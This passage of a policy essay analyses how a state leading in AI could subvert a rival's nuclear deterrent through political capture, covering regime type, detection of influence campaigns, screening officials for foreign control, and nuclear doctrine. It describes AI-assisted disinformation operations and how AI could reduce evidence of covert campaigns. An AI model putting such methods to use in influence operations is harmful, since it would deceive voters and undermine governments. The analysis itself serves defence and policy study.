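Political work could also start earlier, because it needs no new factories or launch sites. An attacker might already have useful contacts before its lead was large enough for a military programme. Winter-Levy notes that rivals can see new sensors and missile defences but may not notice when a state gets better at using AI to process intelligence it already collects. Much political preparation would be similarly hard to see.

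Governments can respond quickly to political interference once they notice it. Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of the 2024 presidential election 12 days after the vote, although the country didn't elect a president until May 2025. A ruler can dismiss an adviser or ban a foreign AI system in an afternoon. These defences stop working when the person who would have to order them is under foreign control. A state facing a military build-up doesn't have this problem, since its leaders still want to disperse their missiles and build decoys.

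Pimpale's point that early defences work much better than late ones therefore seems to apply even more strongly to politics. A government can buy AI from several suppliers before anyone has compromised its advisers, but after a successful capture it may no longer want to.

An attacker could also combine the two methods. Pimpale lists cyberattacks and staged incidents as ways to delay retaliation while missiles destroy the silos. A trusted adviser who persuaded the leader to wait for more information could have the same effect. The attacker would need less political control than a full capture requires, but it would still need to find the submarines at sea.

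### How regime type changes the timing

An autocrat can change course quickly. After about nine months of secret talks, Muammar Gaddafi announced in December 2003 that Libya would give up its nuclear programme, and American aircraft carried away equipment the next month. Libya had no finished bombs, so there was less to remove than there would be in China or Russia. Still, Gaddafi didn't need a legislature's approval, and Libyans had no election in which they could reject the decision.

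A foreign patron can lose its influence over an autocrat just as quickly. The Soviet Union spent years arming and training Egypt's forces, but in July 1972 President Anwar Sadat ordered its military advisers to leave, and thousands had gone within weeks. A nuclear-armed ruler under foreign direction could also break with his patron while he still had working missiles.

Democracies tend to change foreign policy more slowly than other states. Leeds and Mattes (2022), in *Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change*, studied military alliances, UN votes, economic sanctions and trade. They found that foreign policy is more likely to change when a new leader depends on different social groups from the last one, but that democracies are often steadier than other states after such a change of leader. The exception was trade, which democracies changed too. The data cover countries with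 more than half a million people between 1919 and 2018.

In a *Book Talk* interview about the study, Mattes (2023) gave two explanations. Democratic leaders need the support of a large part of the population, so successive leaders usually share many supporters. Legislatures, courts and officials can also obstruct a change. In his first term, for example, Donald Trump often criticised NATO, but the United States stayed in the alliance, and Congress stopped him from lifting sanctions on Russia.

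None of the four policies concerns nuclear weapons, and a president can refuse to retaliate without asking Congress. But Mattes says governments decide their United Nations votes without legislative approval, and democracies' votes were relatively steady too. This suggests that the need for broad support makes leaders cautious even where nobody can stop them. She also warns that polarisation and democratic decline could weaken both sources of stability, which matters for the United States because its V-Dem score fell in 2025.

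An attacker would therefore usually need longer to change a democracy's nuclear policy, but might expect the change to last at least until the next election. Reversing it would then depend on the condition of the arsenal as well as on the voters. Knox (2026) writes in *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits* that the United States and Russia could each field hundreds more weapons within weeks now that the New START treaty has expired, and could double their deployed forces within a few years. They could do this because they keep large reserves.

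Kristensen and colleagues estimate that the United States has about 20,000 plutonium cores from dismantled warheads in storage. Making new cores would be slower than reusing these, because Los Alamos will be the only American site producing them until 2035, according to the Arms Control Association's *NNSA Charts Buildup as Delays Mount*. Britain could be in a much worse position if an independent Scotland expelled Britain's nuclear submarines. The Scottish Affairs Committee warned that building replacement facilities elsewhere could take more than 20 years.

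In an autocracy, the attacker may get its first concession sooner but then has to keep control of the ruler while the slow physical work continues. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a captured Russian president has a 5 per cent chance each year of dying, losing power or breaking with his patron. Dismantling all of Russia's warheads would take 27 years at 200 a year, and the chance that the patron would keep control throughout is

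0.95²⁷ ≈ 0.25

To finish within four years, Russia would have to dismantle about 1,355 warheads a year, close to the American record. The patron would have about an 81 per cent chance of keeping control for that long, but the faster pace would give Russian officers a much more obvious reason to remove the president.

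## Whether the attempt would be detected, and what would follow

A foreign power that needs years to disarm a rival must avoid being stopped in that time. The campaign doesn't have to be perfectly secret, because the rival's government can know a good deal about it and still not know enough to act. The government might separately discover that a campaign exists, who is running it, what they want, and whether it is working.

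If British officials found 5,000 fake accounts arguing against Trident, they would know that a campaign existed. Payment records might lead them to a marketing company in Cyprus, and a defector might tell them which intelligence service had hired it. They would still have to work out whether the service wanted to disarm Britain or only to make British voters angrier with one another. They would find it hardest to tell whether the campaign was working, because a voter who turned against Trident after reading the posts might have done so anyway.

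### Who is looking

In a democracy, many people look for such campaigns, most of them outside the government. Journalists trace funding, technology companies monitor how people use their products, and opposing parties have a strong incentive to expose foreign help for their rivals. Courts can compel witnesses to testify. One group's discovery often gives another a lead. For example, OpenAI started investigating a Russian network of websites and social media accounts after reading a threat report from Meta, according to OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2024).

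The government's role in detecting interference can shrink. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Are the U.S. Midterms Vulnerable to Foreign Meddling?* reports that the Trump administration has scaled back its efforts against foreign disinformation. During the 2024 election, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency ran a war room to exchange intelligence with state and local officials. Political Wire's *CISA Retreats From Election Security Ahead of Midterms* (2026) quotes a *New York Times* report that the agency would be largely absent in November 2026.

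American intelligence agencies were still tracking Russian, Chinese and Iranian campaigns, but cuts had left officials less able to share what they learned, according to CNN reporting quoted in Political Wire's *Election Officials Brace for Foreign Threats* (2026). *No evidence of successful foreign meddling in 2024 election, spy agencies found* (Matishak, 2026) reports that officials planned no public warnings before the midterms. In 2024 they had sometimes issued more than one a week.

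An autocrat relies mainly on his security services to detect such an attempt. They can read private messages, question anyone, and treat any contact with foreigners as suspicious, so they would probably notice a large online campaign or a clumsy approach to a general. Their position is much weaker when the target is close to the ruler. In May 1973, West German investigators already suspected Chancellor Willy Brandt's aide Günter Guillaume of spying, and the interior minister told Brandt, although they needed almost another year to arrest Guillaume. A Chinese investigator with similar suspicions about one of Xi Jinping's oldest friends would take a great risk by reporting them.

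If a foreign power controls an autocrat, his security services have nobody above him to report it to, whereas a democracy can investigate its own leader. Robert Mueller, a special counsel, spent 22 months investigating Russian interference in the 2016 American election and any links between Russia and Donald Trump's campaign. He found that Russia had interfered extensively but did not establish that the campaign had conspired with it. The investigation was slow and didn't settle the argument between the parties, but officials in Moscow or Pyongyang could not have begun a similar one into their own leader.

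### Days for a fake video, decades for a spy

Călin Georgescu, a nationalist critical of NATO, came first in Romania's presidential election on 24 November 2024, with about 23 per cent of the vote. Polls had put him in single figures, and he said he had spent nothing on his campaign. The Constitutional Court confirmed the result on 2 December. Two days later, the president released intelligence files describing about 25,000 TikTok accounts that had become very active two weeks before the vote. The court annulled the election on 6 December, when Romanians abroad were already voting in the run-off.

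Romanian officials therefore took only ten days to show the public that a campaign existed. In the files, they compared its methods with Russian operations elsewhere and identified one TikTok account whose owner had reportedly paid about $381,000 to users promoting Georgescu, but they did not establish who was behind the campaign as a whole. Later that month, the news site Snoop reported that the tax authority had traced one of the TikTok campaigns that helped Georgescu back to the National Liberal Party, a governing party with its own candidate. The party denied intending to help him. Prosecutors later described wider Russian involvement, but nobody has shown how many votes the accounts changed.

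Romanian authorities barred Georgescu from the repeat election in May 2025. Another nationalist, George Simion, won 41 per cent in the first round, slightly more than their combined share in 2024, but lost the run-off. This suggests that most of Georgescu's voters wanted a nationalist, even if TikTok influenced which one they chose. The court did not have this evidence when it cancelled more than nine million votes, but if it had waited, it would have been ruling on a president who had already won.

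AI companies can sometimes observe how a campaign is run. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (8 October 2026) disclosed one Russian and one Iranian operation that had used ChatGPT. The Russian operators controlled a supposed research institute in Latin America, whose local staff apparently didn't know whom they worked for, and spread fakes meant to damage Ukraine's reputation. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) notes that a news outlet had reported one of the false videos in March. The public learned about the Russian operators only seven months later, and OpenAI still could not say which agency or company employed them.

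The Iranian operation placed almost 100 articles under the names of seven invented journalists. According to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, the earliest dated from July 2025 and the latest from October 2026, so editors had been accepting them for about 15 months. OpenAI thought the accounts looked like the work of a commercial firm but couldn't identify it.

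Even the operators may not have known how well they were doing. In reports to their superiors, the Russians took credit for events they had nothing to do with, and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) quotes OpenAI's warning not to take such claims at face value. But some effects were real. The operators said they had impersonated an education authority in Peru and got schools to hold events featuring Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles revile. At least one event took place, Polish media reported it, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament then suggested barring Bandera's supporters from the country.

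The Russians mostly used ChatGPT to write those internal reports, which helped get them caught, as the researcher Darren Linvill says in NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). A state far ahead in AI would write its reports with its own models, so no foreign company would see them.

Researchers exposed one Russian operation much faster during the American midterm campaign. On 20 October 2026 a new account on X posted videos falsely accusing James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, of misconduct. One had about 857,000 views within 24 hours. By 23 October several research groups had identified Storm-1516, a Russian operation they already knew, as the likely source, according to NPR's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026). X had suspended the original account by then. But Google's and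 Microsoft's chatbots had repeated the accusation to users, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* describes. Researchers still don't know whether the video lost Talarico any votes.

Official findings don't answer that question either. In October, two senior Democrats told reporters about a classified assessment of the midterms, which found that Russia was trying to harm their party and that no country was trying to tamper with votes (Matishak, 2026, *Democrat lawmakers say Russia is aiming to undermine party ahead of midterms*). The agencies' review of the 2024 election found no successful interference, although Russia, China and Iran had all run influence campaigns. A finding that nobody tampered with votes is weak evidence of whether anyone changed voters' minds. The agencies were supposed to declassify the 2024 review in 2025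 but had not done so by late September 2026, so any public finding on the midterms could also take a long time.

Officials who secretly work for a foreign power have gone undetected for much longer than any of these campaigns. Aldrich Ames of the CIA began selling secrets to the KGB in April 1985, and the FBI arrested him in February 1994. For most of that time, the CIA knew something was wrong because its Soviet informants kept disappearing. Ames passed two lie-detector tests in those years and paid $540,000 in cash for a house.

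Robert Hanssen of the FBI first spied for Moscow in 1979 and was still spying, after long breaks, when the FBI arrested him in 2001. The bureau had spent years investigating the wrong man, a CIA officer named Brian Kelley, and identified Hanssen only after paying a former Russian intelligence officer $7 million for a file.

The Soviet services were no quicker to catch Dmitri Polyakov, a general in military intelligence who began helping the Americans in the early 1960s. Hanssen betrayed him in 1979, but Moscow did not arrest him until 1986, after Ames had betrayed him too.

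These men stole information, and the damage they did, including the deaths of informants, was a clue that a spy existed. A captured official who only gives softer advice about a rival would not leave that kind of evidence.

### What the known cases leave out

Known cases make detection look faster than it is. Suppose foreign powers start 100 operations on the same day, and each year investigators find 10 per cent of those still hidden. Investigators then take ten years on average to find an operation. After five years, a historian would know of about 41 operations, which investigators took 2.8 years on average to find. The other 59 would still be running and would not appear in the historian's records.

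Many influence campaigns go unnoticed because almost nobody reads them, so an operation that stays hidden hasn't necessarily succeeded. A campaign that reaches millions of voters gives millions of people a chance to notice something odd. A foreign power probably couldn't turn most of the British public against Trident without anyone suspecting it, although people might suspect the wrong country. A private friendship with one minister, however, could matter a great deal and leave very little evidence.

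AI could also remove the kind of evidence that exposed Hanssen, which came from someone on the other side who knew about him and sold the information. If AI systems did most of the planning and writing for a campaign, there would be fewer people who could defect, boast or sell a file. The systems would still keep records, which a rival might steal, but a state far ahead in AI would probably be good at protecting them.

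### Fifty innocent officials for every five guilty

A government that suspects foreign influence could test all its senior officials for it, perhaps with an AI system that reviews their messages, travel and finances. Suppose that 5 officials out of 1,000 are working for a foreign power, and that the test catches 90 per cent of them but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the loyal ones. On average it gives these results:

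| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 5 captured officials | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| 995 loyal officials | 49.75 | 945.25 |

The test flags about 54 people, and the share of them who are guilty is

4.5 ÷ 54.25 ≈ 0.083

Only about 8 per cent of the 54 people who fail this fairly good test are guilty, because loyal officials far outnumber captured ones. Giving those 54 a second test of the same quality would raise the share to about 62 per cent, though the two tests together would miss one of the five traitors. This works only if the two tests produce different errors. For example, if both count frequent foreign travel as grounds for suspicion, an innocent diplomat will fail both.

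Patient investigators can work through a list of 54 names, but investigations also do harm. James Angleton, the CIA's head of counter-intelligence, spent years in the 1960s and early 1970s looking for a Soviet agent inside the agency. He never found one, but he damaged the careers of several loyal officers, and Congress later let the CIA compensate some of them.

An autocrat might dismiss or jail everyone on the list. This would remove four or five traitors and about 50 loyal officials, which a ruler who fears for his life might accept. Xi has accepted heavy losses of experienced commanders in his military purges. The remaining officials would learn to avoid anything that looks suspicious, including telling the ruler that a foreign government has a reasonable point.

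A rival can encourage this by planting evidence against loyal officials. If that made another 50 of them fail the test, the guilty share would drop to about 4 per cent, and the purge would do damage even if the rival had captured no one. In 1937 Joseph Stalin had Marshal Mikhail Tukhachevsky and other senior commanders shot as foreign agents. A German intelligence officer later claimed that his service had forged evidence against Tukhachevsky. Most historians doubt that Stalin needed the forgery, but the purge removed many of the Red Army's best officers four years before Germany invaded.

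In democracies, false alarms are more likely to become accusations between parties. In July 2026, Trump alleged in a televised address that China had sought to influence the 2020 election, which he lost. The documents he declassified added detail about China's collection of voter data but gave American intelligence agencies no reason to stop rejecting his claims (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Declassified China intelligence fails to back up Trump's false claims*). Before the midterms, senior Democrats told reporters they had rehearsed what to do if he cited foreign interference to reject the results (CBS News, *Top intel Democrats say they've "war-gamed" how to react*).

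On election day, an election security centre reported only limited threats, but faulty equipment in New York and Florida set off unfounded claims of Democratic interference (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Election security center reports limited threats as voting glitches fuel fraud claims*). Democrats won both houses of Congress, and within a week Trump renewed his baseless allegations of fraud (BNN Bloomberg, 2026, *Trump revives election fraud claims after crushing midterm defeat*).

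Trump's opponents have raised false alarms too. In October 2020 more than 50 former intelligence officials said in a letter that emails from a laptop belonging to Joe Biden's son looked like a Russian operation. They admitted they had no evidence of this, and none emerged. News organisations later authenticated many of the emails.

After a few such episodes, many voters will assume that any warning about foreign influence is a trick by the other party. A foreign power can then run a real campaign more safely. It might leave evidence for the losing side to find, since a dispute over the winner's legitimacy would also weaken the government.

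### Exposure, expulsion and retaliation in kind

Exposure is the easiest response, but it often has little lasting effect. OpenAI exposed the "Stop News" operation in October 2024, and the same operators returned. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes banning them again a year later. By then they were also using other companies' AI tools to make videos. But a politician or adviser whom journalists expose as a foreign agent is much harder to replace than a set of accounts.

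Governments can also expel diplomats and impose sanctions. The United States expelled 35 Russian officials in December 2016, seven weeks after the election in which Russia had interfered. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, says Russia has spread disinformation in every American election cycle since. The expulsions may have prevented something worse, but they weren't a strong deterrent.

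A target may also retaliate with political warfare of its own. When crowds protested in Moscow in December 2011, Vladimir Putin accused Hillary Clinton, then the US secretary of state, of giving them a signal. He tightened the laws on foreign-funded organisations, and American intelligence agencies later listed his grudge against Clinton among his likely reasons for interfering in the 2016 US election. He made no nuclear threat over the protests, though he was never close to losing power.

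A state far behind in AI would struggle to match the attacker's persuasion. It might instead sabotage the campaign, for instance by attacking the data centres behind it, which would give the attacker a much clearer reason to retaliate.

### Nuclear doctrine and political subversion

Governments publish fairly little about when they would use nuclear weapons, and what they publish is partly meant to impress other countries. Israel publishes nothing. The other eight have said the following:

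| State | Stated conditions for nuclear use | Would they cover political subversion? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Extreme circumstances, to defend its own or its allies' vital interests (2022 review) | Not mentioned |
| United Kingdom | Extreme circumstances of self-defence, including the defence of NATO allies | Not mentioned |
| France | A threat to its vital interests, which it deliberately leaves vague | Not mentioned |
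| Russia | Among others, conventional aggression that critically threatens its sovereignty or territory, and enemy action that would disrupt its nuclear retaliation (2024 policy) | Not directly |
| China | Only after a nuclear attack | No |
| India | Only after a nuclear attack, or a major chemical or biological one | No |
| Pakistan | No full doctrine, but a general named four conditions in an interview | Yes |
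| North Korea | Among others, a catastrophic crisis threatening the state's existence | Possibly |

Pakistan is the clearest exception, because it has said that subversion could cross its nuclear threshold. General Khalid Kidwai, who ran the Strategic Plans Division, described its thresholds to two Italian physicists, who published their account in early 2002. Three were the loss of a large part of Pakistan's territory, the destruction of much of its army or air force, and economic strangulation. The fourth was an Indian effort to destabilise Pakistan politically or cause large-scale internal subversion. Pakistan seems very unlikely to bomb an Indian city over a propaganda campaign, and Kidwai may mainly have wanted India to be careful.

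Russia's 2014 military doctrine lists attempts to destabilise the country and to weaken young people's patriotism among its military dangers. Russia's nuclear policy doesn't make either a reason to use nuclear weapons. Its clause about disrupting retaliation might cover a foreign power that corrupted the AI systems or officers in the chain of command. The Kremlin could also interpret "sovereignty" broadly enough to cover political attacks, though the text refers to aggression with conventional weapons.

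A ruler facing overthrow probably wouldn't consult his country's written nuclear doctrine. A personalist ruler may see little difference between his own fall and an attack on the state. In 2014 Vyacheslav Volodin, then a senior Kremlin official, said that without Putin there was no Russia. China's leaders count the country's political system among its core interests, alongside its territory. If the party were collapsing, nothing would force them to keep their promise never to use nuclear weapons first.

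A nuclear threat would be of little use against most plots. A ruler can't frighten his own bodyguards or the crowd outside his palace with one, so he would have to direct it at a foreign sponsor who could call the plot off. He would need to know who the sponsor was, and the sponsor would need enough control to stop what it had started. His officers would also have to believe him. Generals who already expect him to fall might rather serve his successor than risk a nuclear war for him. The threat would therefore be most credible early on, but that is also when he would have the least evidence.

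The attacker could easily misjudge such a threat. Perkovich (2026), in *How to Assess Nuclear ‘Threats’ in the Twenty-First Century*, separates vague allusions to nuclear weapons from explicit threats, and symbolic gestures from real preparations to fire. The American broadcaster Voice of America counted 135 Russian nuclear threats between February 2022 and December 2024. Perkovich thinks most were only allusions or gestures. At least once, in autumn 2022, evidence indicated that Russian commanders were preparing for possible nuclear use in Ukraine. A government used to the other statements might have missed the serious one.

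Warnings can also fail to arrive. During a crisis with India in 1986 and 1987, a leader of Pakistan's nuclear programme told an Indian journalist that Pakistan would use the bomb if its existence was in danger. The journalist then spent several weeks looking for a publisher who would pay more for the interview.

Rebecca Hersman, an American nuclear policy specialist, argues in *Wormhole Escalation in the New Nuclear Age* (2020) that rivals have no shared understanding of how serious disinformation and hacking are compared with ordinary military attacks. She thinks a crisis could jump from online manipulation straight to the nuclear level, skipping the many steps that strategists used to expect between a minor incident and nuclear war. This could happen, for example, if leaders came to fear "political decapitation", the removal of a government by manipulation and cyberattack, even if nobody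 was attempting it. During a real confrontation with a nuclear rival, a ruler who sees a false report that his generals have deserted him might react before anyone could check it.

### Responding without a clear moment

Amodei worries that a country could fall to surveillance and propaganda without a clear moment at which to respond. False alarms are a reason not to respond at the first sign of trouble. If a warning is right only 8 per cent of the time, a government that made a nuclear threat after each one would threaten a country that had not attacked it more than nine times out of ten. But if the government waits until it is certain, the foreign power may already control the person who would have to act.

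The best solution is probably to require less evidence for responses that do little harm if they are mistaken. A government that knows only that a campaign exists can change its AI suppliers, ask for a second opinion on its briefings, and postpone any irreversible cut to its arsenal. These steps are easy to undo and don't require it to name a sponsor. Expelling diplomats requires good evidence of who is responsible. A nuclear threat makes sense only if the government also knows that the campaign is aimed at its survival and is close to succeeding.

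The weakness of this policy is that someone still has to notice the danger and order the easy steps. Legislators can write some of these steps into law in advance. For example, they could require an independent review before any government stops submarine patrols, even if the leader has been compromised. An autocrat could set up a similar review, but he would have to give officials the power to delay his orders and a duty to ask whether he was a traitor.

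The three ways of ending a deterrent also differ in how apparent the end would be. Opponents of dismantling would have years to object, even if they never discovered foreign involvement. Subordination might become visible only when the ruler gives his patron something that no independent government would give. If a leader has secretly decided never to fire, the first clear sign might be his failure to retaliate after an attack.
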